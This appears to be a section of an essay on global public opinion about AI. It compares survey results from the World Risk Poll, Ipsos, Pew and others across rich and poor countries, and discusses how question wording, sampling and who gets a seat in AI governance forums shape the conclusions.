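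Knowledge also does not always make people more positive. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a British survey in which people with degrees who felt well informed about technology were less likely than others to see facial recognition as beneficial. People can also know a lot about what is at stake without understanding the technology. A farmer in Uganda may never have used a chatbot but know how the local police treat people, or what happened when earlier technologies arrived.

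Another way to meet the objection is to give people information before asking for their views. The institute suggests a global citizens' assembly on AI, modelled on one that discussed the climate in 2021. An independent evaluation found that the climate assembly had trouble influencing institutions. Recruitment is also difficult. Dreksler and colleagues report that some OpenAI-funded experiments in public decision-making struggled to recruit people across the digital divide. Interviewers who visit homes can reach those people more easily, but a short interview records their first reaction rather than a considered view.

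A more serious problem is that international forums mostly give seats to governments, which may not share their publics' views. In Kenya, for example, most respondents in the 2021 poll expected AI to do harm, but in 2025 the government published a national strategy to make the country a regional leader in AI. Public opinion may have changed in between, and a government can reasonably pursue an industry that worries its citizens. But giving Kenya's government a seat does not necessarily represent the Kenyans who expect harm.

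The poll also gives reason to doubt that people would want their governments to speak for them on every question about AI. Lloyd's Register Foundation found that more than half of internet users in Central and Western Africa, Southern Africa and Southeastern Asia were very worried that their government would use their personal information without permission.

Rich countries have this problem too. In a British survey cited by Brookings, 68% of adults had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively. The objection is a good reason to involve citizens directly as well as governments, but it doesn't justify leaving the seats to the richest countries.

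People also disagree about what inclusion means. Many governments and UN agencies take it to mean access. Abraham's *UN report warns AI may widen gap between rich and poor* reports UNDP's warning that wealthier nations will capture most of AI's benefits unless digital access, education and infrastructure improve for everyone. On this view, the main danger for poor countries is being left out, and strict rules could increase that danger.

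The Ethiopian cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that AI systems imported from the West hold back local products and leave the continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure. If she is right, wider access to those systems could increase the harm, and African countries would need the means to build their own technology and the power to reject some imports.

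A country can promote AI's benefits while guarding against its harms, for instance by subsidising AI for medical diagnosis and banning facial recognition in the street. These aims conflict when a foreign company offers investment in return for light regulation. Some people who expect harm from AI would refuse such an offer, while others would accept it because they fear being left behind more than they fear the harm.

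## Whether people in poorer countries are wary or hopeful about AI

Lloyd's Register Foundation describes people in low- and lower-middle-income countries as the most wary of AI, but the Ipsos surveys that supply most of the AI Index's country rankings suggest that people in emerging economies are hopeful and people in the West are sceptical. Both accounts rest on interviews from 2021. They differ mostly because the surveys asked different questions, and partly because different groups of people answered them.

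### No gap between rich and poor in 2019

The World Risk Poll has not always found people in poorer countries warier of AI. In the 2019 wave, Lloyd's Register Foundation found that 44% of people in high-income countries and 45% in low-income countries expected AI to help. In Eastern Africa, the most pessimistic region two years later, 45% expected help and 30% expected harm.

Pessimism was highest in Southern Europe, Latin America and Northern America. Vision of Humanity's *Lloyd's Register World Risk Poll Snapshot*, from the think tank Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that 51.8% of people in France expected harm, as did 47.7% in the United States, 35.9% in the United Kingdom and 9.4% in China. All four countries invest heavily in AI, so living in a country that develops the technology did not reliably make people hopeful about it.

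Much of the coverage of these results drew on a 2020 briefing by Neudert and colleagues at the University of Oxford. The briefing treated Europe as one region and ranked it third for expected harm from AI (43%), behind Latin America and North America, with East Asia last (11%). The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI, finds new Oxford study* (2020), said in summary that the West was more worried than the East. That summary doesn't clearly account for Africa, where more people expected AI to help than to harm.

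The release also describes 47% of North Americans as worried about the "use of AI in public life", but interviewers had asked about the effect of thinking machines on people in the country. The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020) repeated the regional figures and quoted the question correctly, but introduced the research as a study of opinions on using AI in decision-making.

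After the 2021 wave, press coverage focused on income instead. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reported that "clear majorities" across the low-income regions expected harm, although only Eastern Africa had such a majority.

### Why the order of the regions changed

The order changed because people answered differently in 2021, not because the Oxford researchers used different methods. They grouped countries into nine regions where the foundation used 15, which hid the fact that Southern Europe was more pessimistic than Latin America. But like the foundation, they weighted countries by population and kept people who chose neither help nor harm in the total. For regions that both define in much the same way, such as Latin America and Eastern Asia, their 2019 percentages are identical.

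| Region | Help 2019 (%) | Harm 2019 (%) | Help 2021 (%) | Harm 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe | 37 | 51 | 44 | 35 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 26 | 49 | 30 | 34 |
| Northern America | 41 | 47 | 33 | 34 |
| Southern Africa | 43 | 37 | 24 | 37 |
| Eastern Africa | 45 | 30 | 22 | 51 |
| Southeastern Asia | 37 | 25 | 33 | 27 |
| Eastern Asia | 59 | 11 | 57 | 13 |

Some of the change reflects which countries took part. Lloyd's Register Foundation warns in its 2021 methodology that this can make regional comparisons between the waves misleading. Eastern Africa had 11 countries in the poll in 2019 and seven in 2021.

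The missing countries, which include Ethiopia, may explain a good part of the rise, but not all of it. As a rough calculation, suppose they held 45% of the region's adults. If only 9% of people in them had expected harm, as in China, which had the lowest share in the 2019 poll, the other seven countries would have averaged 47% to produce the regional figure of 30%. If the share had been 20%, which is more plausible, the other seven would have averaged about 38%. In 2021 the figure for those seven was 51%.

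The two years are easier to compare in Southern Africa, because most of the region's people live in South Africa, where Gallup visited homes in both years. The share expecting harm stayed at 37%, while the share expecting help fell from 43% to 24% and the share choosing neither rose from 20% to 39%. The share choosing neither also rose sharply in Northern America, and the new question format probably contributed to the rise in both regions. With the new question, answers in Southern Africa shifted from leaning hopeful to leaning worried, although the share expecting harm did not rise.

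In Southern Europe, the switch to telephone interviews may have mattered more. Gallup visited homes in seven of the region's 13 countries in 2019, but in only one of 12 in 2021. The median response rate fell from 34% to 8.5%. Wellcome, a British health charity, also switched its international survey on science from visits to calls in 82 countries between 2018 and 2020. It found that the switch probably affected answers about trust in scientists, but could not establish by how much or in which direction.

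The claim that poorer countries are the most wary therefore rests on a single wave of the poll. Rich countries had moved up the ranking and African countries had moved down, and changes in method probably explain part of both shifts.

### Two surveys from 2021 with opposite results

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* presents the World Risk Poll a few pages after a survey whose results suggest the opposite. In late 2021, Ipsos asked 19,504 adults in 28 countries whether they agreed with several statements about products and services using AI, including that these have more benefits than drawbacks and that they make the respondent nervous.

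The table below compares the answers with those from the poll. For India and South Africa, it uses the poll's figures for Southern Asia and Southern Africa. India has most of the adults in Southern Asia, and South Africa has nearly all of those in Southern Africa.

| Country | Ipsos: more benefits (%) | Ipsos: nervous (%) | Poll: mostly help (%) | Poll: mostly harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 78 | 30 | 56 | 13 |
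| India (poll: Southern Asia) | 71 | 53 | 31 | 36 |
| South Korea | 62 | 32 | 70 | 15 |
| South Africa (poll: Southern Africa) | 57 | 52 | 24 | 37 |
| Japan | 42 | 20 | 62 | 13 |
| Sweden | 40 | 37 | 58 | 14 |
| Germany | 37 | 37 | 59 | 20 |
| United States | 35 | 52 | 32 | 34 |

In both surveys, people in China and South Korea were positive and Americans were not. The results differ for almost everyone else in the table. Indians and South Africans look hopeful in the Ipsos data and wary in the poll, while the reverse is true of Germans, Swedes and Japanese.

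Timing can't explain this. Gallup interviewed Germans in July 2021, Indians between July and October, and South Africans between August and November. Ipsos ran its survey only a little later, a year before the release of ChatGPT.

### The effect of the questions

Ipsos asked about products and services, which people could judge from experience. Gallup asked about machines or robots that think for themselves, and their effect on the country over the next 20 years. The same person could consistently give a positive answer to one survey and a negative answer to the other. A South African might like the translation app on her phone but expect robots to take her neighbours' jobs, while a German might dislike how online services handle his data but expect robots to help a country that is short of workers.

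The question format may also have raised the Indian figures. Ipsos asked people to agree or disagree with statements, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and it is more common in some countries than in others. If it raised the Indian figures, Indians should also have agreed with negative statements more often than most, and they did. Of the 28 countries, India had the highest share of people who said AI products made them nervous, at 53%, and Japan had the lowest, at 20%.

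A crude correction is to subtract the nervous share from the "more benefits" share. Japan then scores 22 points and India 18, although India was 29 points ahead on benefits alone. South Africa scores 5, Sweden 3, Germany 0 and the United States minus 17. The two statements aren't opposites, and plenty of Indians may really be both impressed and nervous, so these scores are not a better measure of optimism. But they show that the ranking of countries depends heavily on one positively worded statement.

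People who don't agree with a survey statement may be neutral rather than opposed. Ipsos' *New Global Poll* (2019) found that 41% of adults in 27 countries agreed that they were worried about the use of AI, 27% disagreed, and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed. Some of the 58% of Japanese respondents who did not say that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks may have been unsure.

### Online panels and probability samples

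Ipsos ran its 2019 survey, like its later AI surveys, on its online platform, Global Advisor. An online panel can represent a country fairly well when almost everyone is online. But in Southern Asia, Lloyd's Register Foundation found that only 42% of men and 19% of women had used the internet in the previous month. An online panel in India therefore leaves out most Indians, especially women.

The people the Ipsos survey reaches are probably more hopeful than those it misses. In the World Risk Poll, people with internet access were 16 percentage points more likely than people without it to expect AI to help. In the Ipsos data, 59% of highly educated respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 45% of those with little education. Younger people, who are more likely to be online, were also more hopeful in the World Risk Poll's 2019 wave. Among women, 42% of those under 30 expected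 AI to help, compared with 28% of those aged 65 and over.

This probably explains only part of the gap between the surveys. If the 16-point difference between people with and without internet access applied in every region, about 42% of internet users in Southern Asia would expect AI to help, compared with 31% overall, and about 29% in Southern Africa, compared with 24% overall. Both estimates are far below the Ipsos figures of 71% and 57%.

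The Southern Africa figures also put an upper limit on the share of internet users who expected help. About 66% of people there were online and 24% of everyone expected help, so even if nobody offline did, the share among internet users was at most 36%. In Latin America, where 80% were online and 30% expected help, the same calculation gives a limit of 38%. Ipsos found that between 55% and 70% of people in its six Latin American countries saw more benefits than drawbacks.

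Panel members may differ from the population in other ways, since they volunteered to answer surveys and may be unusually comfortable with technology, so the real effect could be larger than these estimates. But leaving out people who are offline cannot explain why the Ipsos figure for Germany is 22 points lower than the poll's, because about nine in ten people in Northern and Western Europe were online. The poll has its own weakness there, because very few of the people Gallup telephoned in the region agreed to take part. Even so, differences in the samples alone are unlikely to explain why the Ipsos figure is higher than the poll's in India but lower in Germany, so the questions must account for much of the gap.

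The surveys also cover different countries. The World Risk Poll included eight low-income and 36 lower-middle-income countries in 2021. Only one of the 28 countries in the Ipsos survey, India, was below the upper-middle-income level. The "emerging economies" in the Ipsos data are therefore mostly places such as Mexico, Malaysia and Turkey, and the results are not direct evidence about opinion in Uganda or Mali.

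The World Risk Poll is the better source for the views of a poor country's whole population, because it reached people whom Ipsos could not. The Ipsos survey is better for learning what internet users think of the AI products they have come across. Neither gives a general measure of hope or worry that would stay the same if people were asked a different question.

### Surveys since ChatGPT

The best newer evidence comes from Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, *How People Around the World View AI*, which included Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Pew generally interviews people in person outside North America, Western Europe and a few places in the Asia-Pacific region, so its African samples can include people who are offline.

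Pew asked whether people were more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The results don't divide neatly between rich and poor countries.

| Country | More concerned (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 48 | 10 |
| Kenya | 31 | 17 |
| South Africa | 30 | 18 |
| Germany | 29 | 17 |
| Japan | 28 | 16 |
| India | 19 | 16 |

Kenyans and South Africans gave almost the same answers as Germans and Japanese. Americans were much more concerned, at about half, but so were Brazilians. In Nigeria, 24% were more concerned than excited and about a fifth were more excited than concerned. Concern outweighed excitement in every country in the table, but the data do not show unusual worry in Africa.

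Concern about AI was low in India, but about two thirds of Indians chose neither side, because they either felt both equally or gave no answer. So the low concern is different from the broad approval in the Ipsos survey.

People in developing countries appear more hopeful in other recent surveys. GZERO Media (2026) reports on a June 2026 poll by the research company Public First, which asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. Nigeria had the most positive balance of opinion, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The United States and Canada had the most negative, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. GZERO Media links the optimism to hopes of economic growth, and the pessimism to fears that AI will replace office and entry-level workers.

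The evidence is still unsettled. Brazil was among the four most positive countries in the Public First poll, a year after Pew found it to be one of the most concerned. Opinion may have changed, but the questions also differ. A Brazilian can be more concerned than excited about AI and still think that society will be better for it. The Nigerian result describes Nigerians in general only to the extent that the sample included people in villages and people without internet access.

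UNDP's telephone survey also found hope in poorer countries, where most people expected AI to raise productivity. Unlike an online panel, a telephone survey can reach people who have a phone but no internet. But people who expect AI to raise productivity may not expect it to help them. Factory workers who lost their jobs to AI could still agree that it had made the factory more productive.

The accounting firm KPMG draws a hopeful conclusion about Africa from its study of trust in AI with the University of Melbourne. In *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, published by the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, the firm says the findings match "an openness to innovation" it sees in many African markets. KPMG sells advice on adopting AI, and its impression of these markets is much weaker evidence than a survey of the people who live there.

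### People who are offline

In 2021, about seven in ten people in Eastern Africa, Central and Western Africa and Southern Asia had not used the internet in the previous month. More of them will have gone online since, but the newer surveys provide the least information about those who haven't. Online panels miss them altogether, and telephone surveys miss those without a phone, who are likely to be among the poorest.

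Interviewers who visit homes, as Pew's did, can reach people who are offline, but a national total mixes those people's answers with everyone else's. It can't show whether people who are offline have heard of chatbots or expect anything good from them. The last worldwide figures that separate people with and without internet access are from the World Risk Poll in 2021, when those without access were slightly more likely to expect harm from AI than benefit.

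The 2025 World Risk Poll asked nothing about AI, although Gallup is still able to survey people in poorer countries. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, the poll covered 140 countries and territories, and interviewers spoke to people face to face in 93 of them.
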